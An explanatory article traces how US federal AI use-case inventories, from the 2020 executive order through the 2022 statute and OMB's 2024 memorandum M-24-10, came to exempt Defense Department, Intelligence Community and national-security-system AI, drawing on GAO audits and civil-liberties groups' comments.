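# How federal AI use-case inventories came to exempt national-security and intelligence systems

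## What the inventories are, and the 2020 order that first limited them

An AI use-case inventory is a US federal agency's annual list of the ways it uses artificial intelligence. The agency sends the list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies, and publishes part of it. Each entry is an AI use case, which is a specific situation in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, make decisions or serve the public. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes examples such as software that analyzes camera and radar data for activity at the border and software that picks out scientific specimens for planetary rovers.

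The duty to file inventories began with *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020. It applies to the executive departments and most other executive-branch bodies. The order exempts independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Reserve Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Congress did not repeat that exemption when it put the duty into statute in the *Advancing American AI Act* (2022). OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still cites the 2020 order as a basis for the inventories, along with the statute and an OMB memorandum. Agencies must file "with limited exceptions," which include the whole Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and a class of computer systems that civilian agencies also run.

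A use of AI can be missing from an agency's public list because the use is exempt or because the agency withholds it. The agency does not have to inventory an exempt use at all. It does inventory a withheld use, but leaves it out of the version it publishes. The public sees the same gap either way, but the difference is large inside government, because officials elsewhere can check a withheld entry, while an exempt use may have no entry anywhere.

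### National security systems

"National security system" (NSS) is a legal category much older than the inventories. The current definition is in title 44 of the federal code, among the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) for information security. It covers any information system, telecommunications included, that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization runs on its behalf, provided the system meets at least one of six tests:

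- Its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities.
- It involves cryptologic activities related to national security.
- It involves the command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon or weapons system.
- It is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.
- Procedures for handling classified information protect it at all times.

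The "critical to missions" test excludes systems for routine administrative and business work, such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management. Such a system can still qualify as a national security system under another test. For example, a personnel database qualifies if an agency always keeps it under classified-information procedures.

Agencies apply the definition themselves. Barker (2003), in *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, turned the six tests into a checklist on which a single "yes" makes a system a national security system. The guideline defines "weapons" as those of the US military plus any weapon of mass destruction, and it includes tools for attacking computer networks. It also slightly narrows the exception for routine work by limiting it to systems used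 "exclusively" for such work, a word that the statute lacks. A system can become a national security system after years of ordinary service. If the manager of a military or intelligence mission finds that another agency's system is critical to that mission, the manager must notify the owner, and an owner who disagrees can take the dispute to OMB and to the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian body, puts the question of whether a system is a national security system first in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*, the list its staff work from when they authorize a system.

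The wording began as a purchasing rule. The Brooks Act gave the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, authority over federal computer purchases. On 1 December 1981 Congress exempted some Defense Department purchases from the act, in a provision that became known as the Warner Amendment. The provision, titled *Law inapplicable to the procurement of automatic data processing* in the U.S. Code, already had the first five tests and the payroll exception in nearly their present form. The department had made 141 purchases under it by the time GAO published *ADP Procurement* (1986).

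The boundary caused disputes at once. In *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines For Exempting Certain ADP Equipment* (1982), GAO objected that the Defense Department's interim guidelines left doubtful cases to the department's own officials, and it recommended that OMB and GSA agree to the guidelines. It also found that the label "command and control" could cover ordinary work, since one upgrade described that way was for a passenger reservation system at the Military Airlift Command. The guidelines did bar offices from attaching a small exempt application to an ordinary system and then treating the whole system as exempt. The problems of officials deciding their own exemptions and of systems mixing exempt and ordinary uses both came back in 2020.

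In 1996 the Clinger-Cohen Act extended the five tests beyond defense purchasing. Its definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), applies to systems "operated by the Federal Government," whichever agency runs them. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 added the test for classified systems, which Barker traces to the Computer Security Act of 1987. Congress re-enacted the definition in 2014, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* had the same wording in January 2026. Through these changes, the definition was used to determine who approved computer purchases and who set security standards. Using it to determine what agencies made public was new.

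### The Intelligence Community

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023) for national security law, in title 50, defines the Intelligence Community (IC) by listing its members, beginning with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. Several members are parts of civilian departments: the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the Treasury's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, and an office of the same name at Homeland Security. The list includes only the "intelligence elements" of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Coast Guard and the Department of Energy.

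The president can also add an element of any department to the list, as can the Director of National Intelligence and the head of that department acting together. An exemption tied to the list can therefore grow without any change to the rules on AI.

### Executive Order 13960 clause by clause

Section 5 of the order creates the inventories and sets the first limit on them. It gave the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of the agencies' technology heads, 60 days to publish the criteria and format. Agencies then had 180 days to list their current and planned uses, so the first inventories were due by the end of July 2021, and they had to repeat the process every year. The duty covers only "non-classified and non-sensitive" use cases. "Non-classified" has a settled meaning in federal law, but the order doesn't define "non-sensitive", so each agency has to judge what is too sensitive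 to list. Although this isn't strictly an exemption for an agency or a system, it works like one because sensitive uses never enter the inventory.

Section 5(c) of the order also requires agencies, as part of the inventory process, to check the AI they already use against the order's principles, which include accuracy, security, regular monitoring and respect for civil liberties. If an application falls short, the agency has 120 days to draw up and approve a plan to fix or retire it. AI that the order doesn't cover is exempt from both the inventory and this review.

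Sections 5(d) and 5(e) deal with use cases that agencies have already inventoried. Agencies must share their inventories with one another within 60 days and publish them within 120, in both cases "to the extent practicable" and subject to law and policy that protect privacy and sensitive law enforcement, national security and other protected information. Section 5(b) already excludes sensitive use cases from the inventories entirely, while these limits let an agency withhold protected information from the entry for a use case it did list.

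Section 8(b) exempts organizations. It excludes the entire Defense Department, whatever its AI does, so programs that sort invoices are exempt along with those that help aim missiles. It also excludes agencies and components whose functions lie "wholly within" the Intelligence Community. Because of the word "wholly", this exemption covers the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research but not the rest of the department. The FBI as a whole is not exempt, since only its intelligence elements belong to the Intelligence Community, and the order still covers the AI it uses in ordinary criminal cases unless some other limit applies.

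Section 9(d) exempts three kinds of AI, regardless of which agency uses them. Two are unrelated to security: AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors, and AI research and development. The other, section 9(d)(i), covers AI in "defense or national security systems," as defined in title 44 "or as determined by the agency." This exclusion applies "in whole or in part."

Each of those phrases makes the exemption wider than the statute it borrows from. Title 44 has no category of "defense systems." The "or" matters more, because it makes the agency's determination an alternative to the statutory definition. Under the 2003 guideline an agency also decides which of its systems qualify, and it may add its own questions to the checklist, but Barker insists that the decision rest "exclusively" on that definition. Suppose a civilian department regards its cargo-screening software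 as a national security matter, although the software meets none of the six tests. The department could not call it a national security system under the guideline, but it apparently could exempt it under the order. It apparently could also exempt a payroll system that the statutory exception would keep out of the definition.

A narrower reading is possible. The phrase might only confirm that agencies are the ones who apply the statutory tests, as they had done for years. The drafting counts against this, since an "and" would have been enough for that purpose, and "or" normally introduces a second option. Nor does the order attach any conditions to the determination. An agency need not give reasons, tell OMB, or count what it has left out. (Counting came later: OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asks for metrics on use cases that agencies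 do not have to inventory one by one.)

The phrase "in whole or in part" leaves it unclear how the order treats mixed systems. If a department runs one translation model on both visa letters and classified cables, then on a literal reading the order does not apply to the model, because it is used "in part" in a national security system. Arguably, though, the visa work should have its own entry, because agencies inventory use cases rather than models. The Defense Department's 1982 guidelines barred exempting a whole system because a small part of it was exempt, but the 2020 order has no such safeguard.

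### The reason given, and the principles behind it

The order's first section justifies these limits on the grounds that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already adopted principles for AI, not on the grounds of secrecy. The White House declared that those principles ensure that AI in those settings "will benefit the American people and be worthy of their trust." The order's own principles were for AI used elsewhere in government. Section 9(d)(i) accordingly directs agencies to follow the defense and intelligence guidelines where the order does not apply.

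The strength of this reason depends on what the guidelines required. The Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020, after its advisory Defense Innovation Board had spent 15 months on them. According to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in combat and outside it. Staff should answer for the AI they use, take steps against unintended bias, test systems within defined uses, and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. The traceability principle comes closest to requiring disclosure. It calls for transparent and auditable methods and documentation, but it requires only the department's "relevant personnel" to understand the technology.

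The intelligence agencies followed on 23 July 2020, in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020). In their six principles, the agencies promise the public "appropriate transparency" about AI methods, applications and uses, within the limits of security, technology and what law and policy allow them to release. The ethics framework that the Intelligence Community (2020) issued with the principles is a long set of questions for staff, though its introduction says it "is not a checklist." The questions cover who is accountable for a system, which version was running at a given time, and whether anyone has documented the uses the AI was and was not designed for. Careful answers would give an agency most of the information needed for an inventory entry. However, the framework directs the documentation to potential consumers of the AI and to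 auditors.

Neither set of principles includes a public list of uses, or an internal one covering a whole agency. The Defense Department had just adopted its own ethical principles, which overlap with the order's, so it makes sense to spare it a second set. But the order's reason does not justify exempting the department from the inventory, because the department's principles had no equivalent.

Section 5 had already left out everything classified or sensitive, so secrecy does not readily explain the further exemptions in sections 8 and 9. Those exemptions remove AI that is neither classified nor sensitive but belongs to an exempt organization or system. This could cover a good deal of AI, since the Intelligence Community, in its framework, describes its possible uses as starting at "basic business tasks." A defender of the exemptions might argue that many harmless entries, read together,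 could show an adversary where an agency is putting its effort. That is a serious argument for withholding a list from the public but a weaker one for not compiling it, and it does not appear in the order.

### The AI in Government Act of 2020

The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020, twenty-four days after the order, as part of a larger package. Its text contains neither the inventory requirement nor the national-security exemption, though many people take it to be the source of one or the other. The Act is easy to confuse with the order and with the 2022 statute, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to the same section of title 40.

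The Act gave OMB 270 days to send every agency head a memorandum on buying and using AI, after releasing a draft for public comment, and requires updates every two years for a decade. OMB missed the deadline by a wide margin and met the requirement in 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. Within 180 days of the memorandum or any update, each agency must send OMB and post on its website either a plan to comply or a written determination that it does not use AI and does not expect to. The Act does not require compliance plans to list use cases.

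One provision of the Act, which created an AI Center of Excellence inside GSA, came closer to an inventory by requiring the center to collect and publish information about other agencies' AI programs and pilots. The agencies had no matching obligation to report their uses. The section that created the center lapsed after five years, in December 2025.

The Act adopts title 44's definition of "agency" without exceptions. That definition covers the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, so the duty to post a compliance plan, as written, applies to them. The Act lists national security, along with civil rights and civil liberties, among the interests that OMB's guidance should protect, and it includes the Defense Department and ODNI among the bodies the new center was to consult. At the end of 2020, therefore, the inventory duty and all three exemptions from it rested on an executive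 order alone, which any later president could rewrite without Congress.

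## The 2022 statute and what auditors found in the first inventories

Two years after the order, Congress wrote the inventories into law. The Advancing American AI Act took effect on 23 December 2022 as a subtitle of the annual defense authorization act. It exempts the Defense Department from the inventories and the Intelligence Community from all of its provisions. It has no exemption for national security systems, so a civilian agency needs some other authority to leave one off its inventory.

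### How the bill reached the defense act

Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 1353 on 22 April 2021. The original version seems not to have required an inventory. According to a summary on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, OMB was to send agencies a memorandum on how to publish information about their use of AI. This summary probably describes the bill as introduced, because it lists a requirement for OMB to find at least five new uses for AI, while the enacted version requires four. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on 12 May 2021.

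The committee also put a version of the bill into its part of the US Innovation and Competition Act, a large package on research and manufacturing. An undated draft of that part, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Securing America's Future Act*, has an AI subtitle with seven sections. One is headed "Agency inventories and artificial intelligence use cases," which is now the heading of section 7225. None of the seven headings mentions the Intelligence Community. The Senate passed the package in June 2021, and Biden (2021) praised the vote in *Statement of President Joe Biden on Senate Passage of the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act*. LegiScan's *Bill Text* lists the Advancing American AI Act among the package's component titles. The package never became law in that form.

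The AI provisions instead passed as part of the defense bill. The House passed the bill, which included the Act, on 8 December 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Advancing American AI Act*, and the Senate followed on 15 December. By then the bill had grown to 4,408 pages, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022).

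The Intelligence Community exemption looks like an addition to the 2021 draft. The enacted text, archived online by AGORA as *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), has eight sections, and only section 7228, the "Intelligence Community Exception," has no counterpart in the draft. The version of S. 1353 that the committee reported to the Senate also has eight sections, according to the tracking site Congress Docket. This suggests that the committee, not the negotiators of the defense bill, added the exception, but a count of sections is weak evidence. The Defense Department exemption is harder to date because it is a subsection and would not appear in a list of section headings.

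Committees usually explain a bill in a written report. The report on S. 1353 is dated 19 December 2022, according to Texas A&M University's library catalog. That was four days after the Senate voted on the defense bill and eleven days after the House did, so the committee filed the report too late for any reasons it contains to inform either vote. The purposes listed in section 7222 do not explain the exemptions, since they concern competitiveness, modernizing government, and adopting technology in line with values such as privacy and civil liberties.

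One AI expert came close to explaining the exemption when he briefed the news site DefenseScoop on the bill. In remarks reproduced by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, he said that the Defense Department had already done a great deal of work on AI ethics and policy, and that Congress wanted other agencies to do the same. The 2020 order had justified its limits in much the same way. But the expert was discussing section 7224, which covers how agencies buy and protect AI and applies to the Defense Department too.

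A more mundane explanation is that congressional committees divide up oversight, though this is an inference. The Act requires briefings for the committees that oversee civilian government: the Senate committee that wrote it, and the House committees on oversight and on homeland security. Other committees oversee the military and the intelligence agencies, and the same defense act required separate reports to them. Under section 6721, as Stanford HAI summarized it, designated intelligence officials had 180 days to report to the intelligence committees and Senate appropriators on their efforts to develop and adopt AI. The Director of National Intelligence must send a classified report within a year and for three successive years, and inspectors general must audit each agency's adoption of AI within two years. These reports give Congress some view of AI in the intelligence agencies, but they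 mainly cover progress and obstacles, are not a list of uses, and contain much that is secret.

### What section 7225 requires

Section 7225 gives its command to OMB, which must pass it on. By 21 February 2023, 60 days after enactment, OMB's director had to require the head of each agency to do the following:

- "prepare and maintain" an inventory of the agency's AI use cases, both current and planned;
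- share the inventory with other agencies;
- make the inventory available to the public, in a manner that the director determines.

The statute's duties to share and publish the inventory carry the same qualifier as in the 2020 order, including its protection for national security information, but the duty to prepare and maintain the inventory does not. This departs from the order, which asked agencies to inventory only their "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses.

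If the State Department, outside its intelligence bureau, used AI to sort classified cables, the order would exempt that use from the department's inventory. The Act as written would require the department to list the use, but would let it withhold the entry from the public and, where secrecy rules require it, from other agencies.

Secrecy is not much of a practical obstacle to this. A classified annex, stored with the agency's other secrets, would satisfy the duty to prepare and maintain an inventory. Section 7225 does not require an agency to keep the whole inventory in one file or on an unclassified network, or even to send it to OMB, although OMB can ask for it.

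The inventory duty applies "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years," so it ends around 21 February 2028 if the count starts from the 60-day deadline. The Act's provisions on AI contracts and pilot projects lapse in December 2027 because each has a clause ending it five years after enactment. Section 7225 has no such clause, so its subsection encouraging OMB to arrange a central public directory of use cases has no end date, though the directory would have little to list without the inventories. If Congress does not renew the duty, the yearly inventories will depend on the 2020 order and OMB's instructions, as they did before the Act.

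### The Defense Department and the Intelligence Community

Section 7225(d) reads in full, "Nothing in this section shall apply to the Department of Defense." Like the order's exemption, it covers all of the department's AI, but only for the inventories. The rest of the Act still applies to the department. Section 7224(d), for example, requires OMB to develop a way of ensuring that federal contracts for AI, including the Defense Department's, protect privacy and civil rights and settle who owns the data.

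The Intelligence Community has a wider exemption. Under section 7228, "Nothing in this subtitle shall apply to any element of the intelligence community," and the subtitle is the whole Act, so intelligence agencies are exempt from the contract provisions as well as the inventories. Section 7224(d) still has OMB consult the Director of National Intelligence on securing AI training data against tampering, so the head of the Intelligence Community advises on rules that do not bind its members.

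The exemption in section 7228 depends on which agency runs the AI. It covers a scheduling tool at the Central Intelligence Agency but not a system that analyzes intelligence for a Homeland Security office outside the Intelligence Community, even though that system may well qualify as a national security system. The Act uses the membership list in title 50, so an element that the president adds to the list also becomes exempt from the statutory duty. The National Security Agency and the other intelligence agencies inside the Defense Department are also exempt under section 7225(d), and they would still not have to file if Congress repealed only that provision.

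### National security systems in civilian agencies

The Act never uses the term "national security system", though its drafters almost certainly knew it. Section 7224 directs OMB to consider the principles of the 2020 order, which exempts such systems by name. The Act also takes its definition of "agency" from the same chapter of title 44 that defines "national security system".

The drafters also seem to have adopted only some of the order's exclusions. Like the order, the Act leaves common commercial products out of its definition of an "artificial intelligence system." But the definition expressly includes tools built mainly for AI research and has no exception for national security. Even the exclusion for commercial products may not limit the inventories, because section 7225 uses the term "use cases," which the Act does not define.

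When a statute lists its exceptions, lawyers generally presume that the legislature meant to make no others. That presumption does not always hold, but the rest of the Act supports it here. Congress added language protecting national security information to provisions under which information might be shared: the duties to share and publish inventories, and section 7226, on pilot projects that link data from several sources. It added no such language to the duty to keep an inventory, which does not involve sharing information.

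The Act's wording weakens the argument that Congress meant to adopt the order's limits along with its idea of a use-case inventory. Someone defending the exclusion could point out that agencies were already preparing inventories under those limits when the Act passed. But the order had also exempted the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, and Congress would not have needed to exempt them again if the order's limits carried over without mention. Congress also dropped the words "non-classified and non-sensitive," which would have been the easiest ones to copy.

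OMB's role supplies a better argument for the exemption. Agencies get their instructions from OMB, and the Act leaves it to work out many details with the Chief Information Officers Council and other bodies. OMB can surely choose a format or decide whether one chatbot used in ten offices counts as one use case or ten. It is harder to argue that OMB can exclude a whole class of systems. Under the Act, the director "shall require" an inventory of "the artificial intelligence use cases of the agency," and has an express choice of manner only for publication. Still, if OMB tells agencies to omit their national security systems, an agency that does so has followed its instructions, and any breach of the statute is OMB's.

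The Clinger-Cohen Act exempts national security systems from most of chapter 113 of title 40, which covers managing information technology. That exception does not extend to the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as a free-standing law and did not make part of the chapter. The argument for extending it relies on the layout of the U.S. Code, which prints the AI Act as a note under the chapter's first section, as shown in the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal law.

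The statute's text is better read as requiring civilian agencies to include their national security systems in their inventories. The result may seem odd, since the Central Intelligence Agency would list nothing while the Department of Energy would have to list its classified AI. But this unevenness isn't absurd, because a committee responsible for civilian agencies could well want complete lists from them, and the power to withhold entries protects secrets. Excluding these systems therefore has to rest on the 2020 order or on OMB's instructions, and neither can cancel a duty that Congress has imposed.

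### GAO's audit of the first inventories

The first inventories that auditors checked were prepared under the 2020 order. The Act passed during GAO's review, which ran from April 2022 to December 2023, but the auditors tested the inventories against the order and the guidance issued under it. Their findings therefore do not show whether agencies complied with section 7225.

The Chief Information Officers Council did not publish the guidance until October 2021, after the July deadline for the first inventories.

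GAO looked at 23 of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. The auditors left out the Defense Department because they had recently published separate reports on its AI, not because of its legal exemption. They read both the public inventories and the versions that agencies had sent to OMB, so they were not limited to the entries that agencies had chosen to publish.

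Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 use cases for fiscal 2022, and three reported that they had none. NASA and the Department of Commerce reported the most. Agencies were already using AI in only about 200 of these cases, and most of the others were still at the planning stage. The order asked for planned uses as well as current ones, so the total does not measure how much AI the government was using.

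Only five of the 20 inventories gave comprehensive information for every use case. GAO found gaps or mistakes in the other 15:

- Some lacked required details, such as how far along a project was.
- Some did not indicate whether the agency could release a use case to the public.
- Two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI at all.
- Some agencies described a project's stage in terms that the guidance did not provide for, such as "exploratory" or "research and design."

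The missing release markings matter most for secrecy. When an agency marks an entry as not releasable, officials at OMB can see that it decided to withhold the entry and can question that decision. If the field is blank, they cannot tell from the inventory whether the agency has decided to withhold the use case or has not considered the question. The order also excluded research and development from the inventories, so agencies that listed entries at a "research and design" stage may have been including projects they were free to leave out.

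The auditors checked several AI duties, including keeping an inventory. Ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement that applied to them individually, and 12 had met some. The remaining agency was exempt. It was presumably the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since the order does not cover independent regulators, so this exemption probably had nothing to do with national security either.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. It recommended that 15 of them complete their inventories and align the data with the guidance, and that 12 fully implement other requirements, such as planning annual inventory updates. Ten agencies agreed with the recommendations, three agreed in part, four took no position and one disagreed. OMB accepted one recommendation and rejected another, arguing that it had recently taken action on the point, but GAO kept all 35.

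The inventories of 11 selected agencies grew from 571 use cases in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to a GAO report of 29 July 2025 quoted by Citizens Against Government Waste, an advocacy group. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. Agencies were clearly adopting more AI, but better record-keeping could explain part of the increase. These figures are not comparable with the earlier total of 1,200, which came from a larger group of agencies.

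### Systems missing from the lists

GAO ran electronic checks for missing data, duplicates and outliers, compared each inventory with the official template, and questioned agency officials. An audit like this is good at finding faults in entries, such as blank fields, but poor at finding systems that nobody entered.

This limits what anyone can conclude when a system is missing from an inventory. If Homeland Security's inventory omits a border-surveillance model, the department may have classed it as a national security system or judged it too sensitive to list. The model may belong to one of the department's intelligence elements, or the office that runs it may never have answered the request for information. Ordinary error is also a serious possibility, since 15 of 20 inventories had faults in the entries they did contain, so a gap does not prove that a department used an exemption. A department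 could also have a flawless inventory and still have a great deal of exempt AI. State, Treasury, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security were among the 23 agencies, and all have intelligence elements that the order did not require to list anything. The audit contains no estimate of how much AI the exemptions removed.

The Defense Department is exempt from the public inventories but has compiled an internal one. By March 2022, that inventory was far enough along for GAO to review it in *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance*, which GAO cited in its 2023 audit as one reason for leaving the department out. The title makes clear that the process needed work, but the department was listing its AI nine months before Congress excused it from the statutory duty to do so. That makes it hard to defend the exemption on the ground that such a list would be impossible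 to keep. The exemption mainly affects who is entitled to see the list, since section 7225 gives other agencies and the public a qualified claim to a civilian department's inventory but none to the Defense Department's.

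## The 2024 budget office memorandum and the separate rules for national security

The 2022 Act does not exempt national security systems, so any exemption for those in civilian agencies had to come from elsewhere. President Biden created one in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 10.1 of the order gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. It also required OMB to send agencies inventory instructions every year under section 7225(a) of the Act. Section 10.1(i) excludes AI that is part of a national security system from both the guidance and the instructions.

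This clause is narrower than the one in the 2020 order. It relies on the title 44 definition alone and omits both the category of "defense systems" and the phrase that let an agency make its own determination. A department could no longer exempt its cargo-screening software just because it regarded the software as a national security matter. The software would have to meet one of the six statutory tests. Section 10.1 also has no blanket exemption for the Defense Department or the Intelligence Community.

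The order set up a separate process for the excluded AI. Section 4.8 gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a proposed National Security Memorandum to the president. The memorandum was to cover AI in national security systems and AI "for military and intelligence purposes," and to include risk-management practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Section 4.8 did not require an inventory.

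### What M-24-10 required of each group

OMB issued its guidance on 28 March 2024, the order's deadline. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10, requires agencies to appoint chief AI officers, keep inventories, and follow minimum safeguards for AI that affects rights or safety. Its requirements differ for national security systems, the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community.

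The memorandum does not cover national security systems in any agency, civilian or military. Under section 2(c), AI that is part of such a system needs no inventory entry, does not count toward any published total, and is exempt from the minimum safeguards.

The memorandum covered the Defense Department. Section 3(a)(iv) exempted the department from listing its use cases individually, but section 3(a)(v) required it to publish aggregate figures each year, including how many use cases affected rights or safety and whether those complied with the safeguards. Because section 2(c) excluded AI in national security systems, such as weapons and command networks, even complete figures would show little about AI in combat.

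Section 3(a)(iv) also exempts the Intelligence Community from the inventory. M-24-10 did not make clear whether intelligence agencies had to report aggregate figures for AI outside their national security systems, since section 3(a)(v) names the Defense Department only as an example. OMB settled the question in its instructions of 14 August 2024, which exclude all AI "within the Intelligence Community" and require aggregate figures only for the Defense Department and for use cases that other agencies withhold.

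### The rules on withholding

The August instructions replaced the inventory guidance issued under the 2020 order and set a deadline of 16 December 2024. Under new limits on withholding, an agency could keep a use case off the public list only if sharing it would conflict with law or governmentwide policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, and it had to justify the omission. OMB did not allow agencies to withhold a use case merely because the public never deals with the system, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment.

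If only some details were sensitive, the agency had to remove those and publish the rest. If it could not publish the entry at all but could still share it with OMB, it had to report it to OMB. The reporting form included a question about whether the agency should withhold each use case and, if so, why. GAO had found that some of the first inventories lacked this information.

None of these limits applied to national security systems. An agency that withheld a sensitive policing tool had to explain why and include the tool in its aggregate figures, but it had to do neither if it classed the tool as part of a national security system. The stricter rules on withholding therefore made the national security label more attractive to an office that wanted to avoid questions.

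### What the commenters wanted

OMB had published a draft of M-24-10 on 1 November 2023 and taken comments until 5 December. It received 208 written submissions and replied to them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), issued with the final memorandum. The reply summarizes the criticisms without naming the critics, but the main civil-liberties groups published their filings.

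The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) focused on the statutory test that covers any system whose function, operation or use "involves intelligence activities." The test has no minimum threshold, so an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial security purpose. EPIC called this "a loophole that could swallow the rule." Its main example was the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which holds biometric and other personal data on US citizens and foreigners and gives access to the department's facial recognition system. Consular staff use it mainly for decisions about visas, passports and other services, but intelligence agencies can also search it under sharing agreements. Their access would exempt the whole database if the test were read broadly.

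EPIC proposed judging each use separately. If the National Security Agency used the facial recognition system, that use would be exempt, but the State Department's use would stay under OMB's rules. EPIC also wanted OMB to cover "dual-use" systems explicitly and to make agencies justify each exemption.

The Brennan Center (2023), a law and policy institute at New York University, was concerned about how the exemption would apply to intelligence work inside the United States. The FBI uses its facial recognition program for both law enforcement and intelligence. Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, a member of the Intelligence Community, uses a tool called Tangles to scrape the web and build profiles of individuals. The center also pointed out that the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence treat the entire bureau as part of the Intelligence Community, although the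 statute lists only its "intelligence elements." If the FBI applied that interpretation to its inventory, the exemption would also cover AI used in ordinary criminal cases.

The Brennan Center asked OMB to require a detailed rationale for each use case an agency withheld and to publish the number of exemptions by agency. It argued that agencies should not withhold systems already known from press reports or official documents. To show that such disclosure is feasible, it cited local laws that require police departments to report on their surveillance technology. The August instructions partly met this request by requiring justifications and aggregate figures.

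The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023) feared that agencies would use the national security label to shield ordinary policing and immigration tools. It proposed that every agency identify the systems it considered national security systems and explain each decision. It also wanted inventories from the intelligence agencies, subject to strict declassification review. OMB's draft had described AI in these settings as "governed through other policy," which resembles the reason given in the 2020 order. The ACLU answered that those policies were mostly general principles without binding rules, and that the Defense Department's responsible AI toolkit was voluntary.

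Some proposals would have kept a record of AI uses without revealing secrets. In *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology and eight other groups asked for a classified annex for use cases that could not go in the ordinary inventory, and for summary information about any systems left out.

OMB reports that other commenters, whom it does not name, wanted less disclosure and argued that publishing compliance plans, inventories and AI strategies could help attackers. OMB replied that the AI in Government Act requires agencies to publish their compliance plans. For inventories, it pointed to existing procedures for withholding documents, under which agencies can consider how an adversary might use a document.

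An inventory entry might well reveal which tool guards a network or what a border system can detect, but withholding the entry from the public would address that concern. A single internal file of sensitive systems could also attract foreign spies. Keeping a separate classified annex in each agency would reduce that risk.

### OMB's reply on the exemptions

OMB left all three exemptions in place. It cited the "express limitations" in the 2022 Act for the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, and section 10.1(i) of the president's order for national security systems.

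The first reason is sound for the statutory inventory, but the Act does not forbid OMB from asking for similar information under another law. OMB required aggregate figures from the Defense Department even though the Act does not. Elsewhere in the reply, it relied on the AI in Government Act, which exempts neither group, and on its long-standing authority over how agencies manage information. OMB probably could have asked for more, at least from the Defense Department. It may still have thought it improper to restore by memorandum a duty Congress had just lifted.

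The second reason explains why OMB, as part of the Executive Office of the President, could hardly ignore a direct instruction from the President, but it does not explain why the exclusion was lawful. The order told OMB to issue inventory instructions under section 7225(a), and an order cannot narrow a duty that Congress imposed. Both the ACLU and the Brennan Center had pointed out that the Act never mentions national security systems. OMB did not answer this point or claim that the Act exempts them.

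OMB also sought to allay concerns about misuse, writing that the national security label "is not a determination for an agency to make lightly," because federal law limits the grounds for it and systems that carry it must meet stringent cybersecurity rules. The added burden probably discourages agencies from relabeling an ordinary system just to escape the inventory, but it offers no protection where a system already qualifies because an intelligence agency shares it, which was EPIC's main concern. Complying with the cybersecurity rules also does not reveal what the AI is used for.

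After OMB published the final memorandum, the ACLU complained that it "entirely or largely exempts" national security systems and intelligence agencies. Amos Toh, senior counsel at the Brennan Center, told Federal News Network that the memorandum was one of the most robust frameworks for government use of AI but had "major loopholes."

### Four systems under the two sets of rules

The table applies the 2022 Act and M-24-10, as supplemented by the August instructions, to four hypothetical uses, on the assumptions that the border tool on its own meets none of the six tests for a national security system, that the chatbot handles only routine, unclassified personnel questions, and that the State Department system is outside the department's intelligence bureau and is always protected by procedures for classified information.

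| AI use | 2022 Act | M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Border agency's face-matching tool | Agency must list it; may withhold protected information from the public | Agency must list it and justify any withholding |
| Same tool, shared with an intelligence office | Border use stays on the list; the intelligence office's use is exempt | Intelligence office's use is exempt; border use is unclear |
| Defense Department personnel chatbot | Exempt | No individual entry, but the department must include it in aggregate figures |
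| Classified State Department system | Department must list it; may withhold the entry | Outside the memorandum: no entry, count or justification |

The exclusion is hardest to apply when intelligence analysts and other staff share a tool. M-24-10 excludes AI "when it is being used as a component" of a national security system, and it applies to the AI function rather than the whole information system. Both points support EPIC's approach, under which an officer checking a traveler's face at the border is not using a national security system merely because an intelligence analyst can run the same software. But the statutory definition covers an entire information system if its use "involves intelligence activities." If the analyst's searches turn the shared system into a national security system, the officer is also using a component of one. Commenters had asked OMB to settle this question,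 but it repeated the exclusion without doing so.

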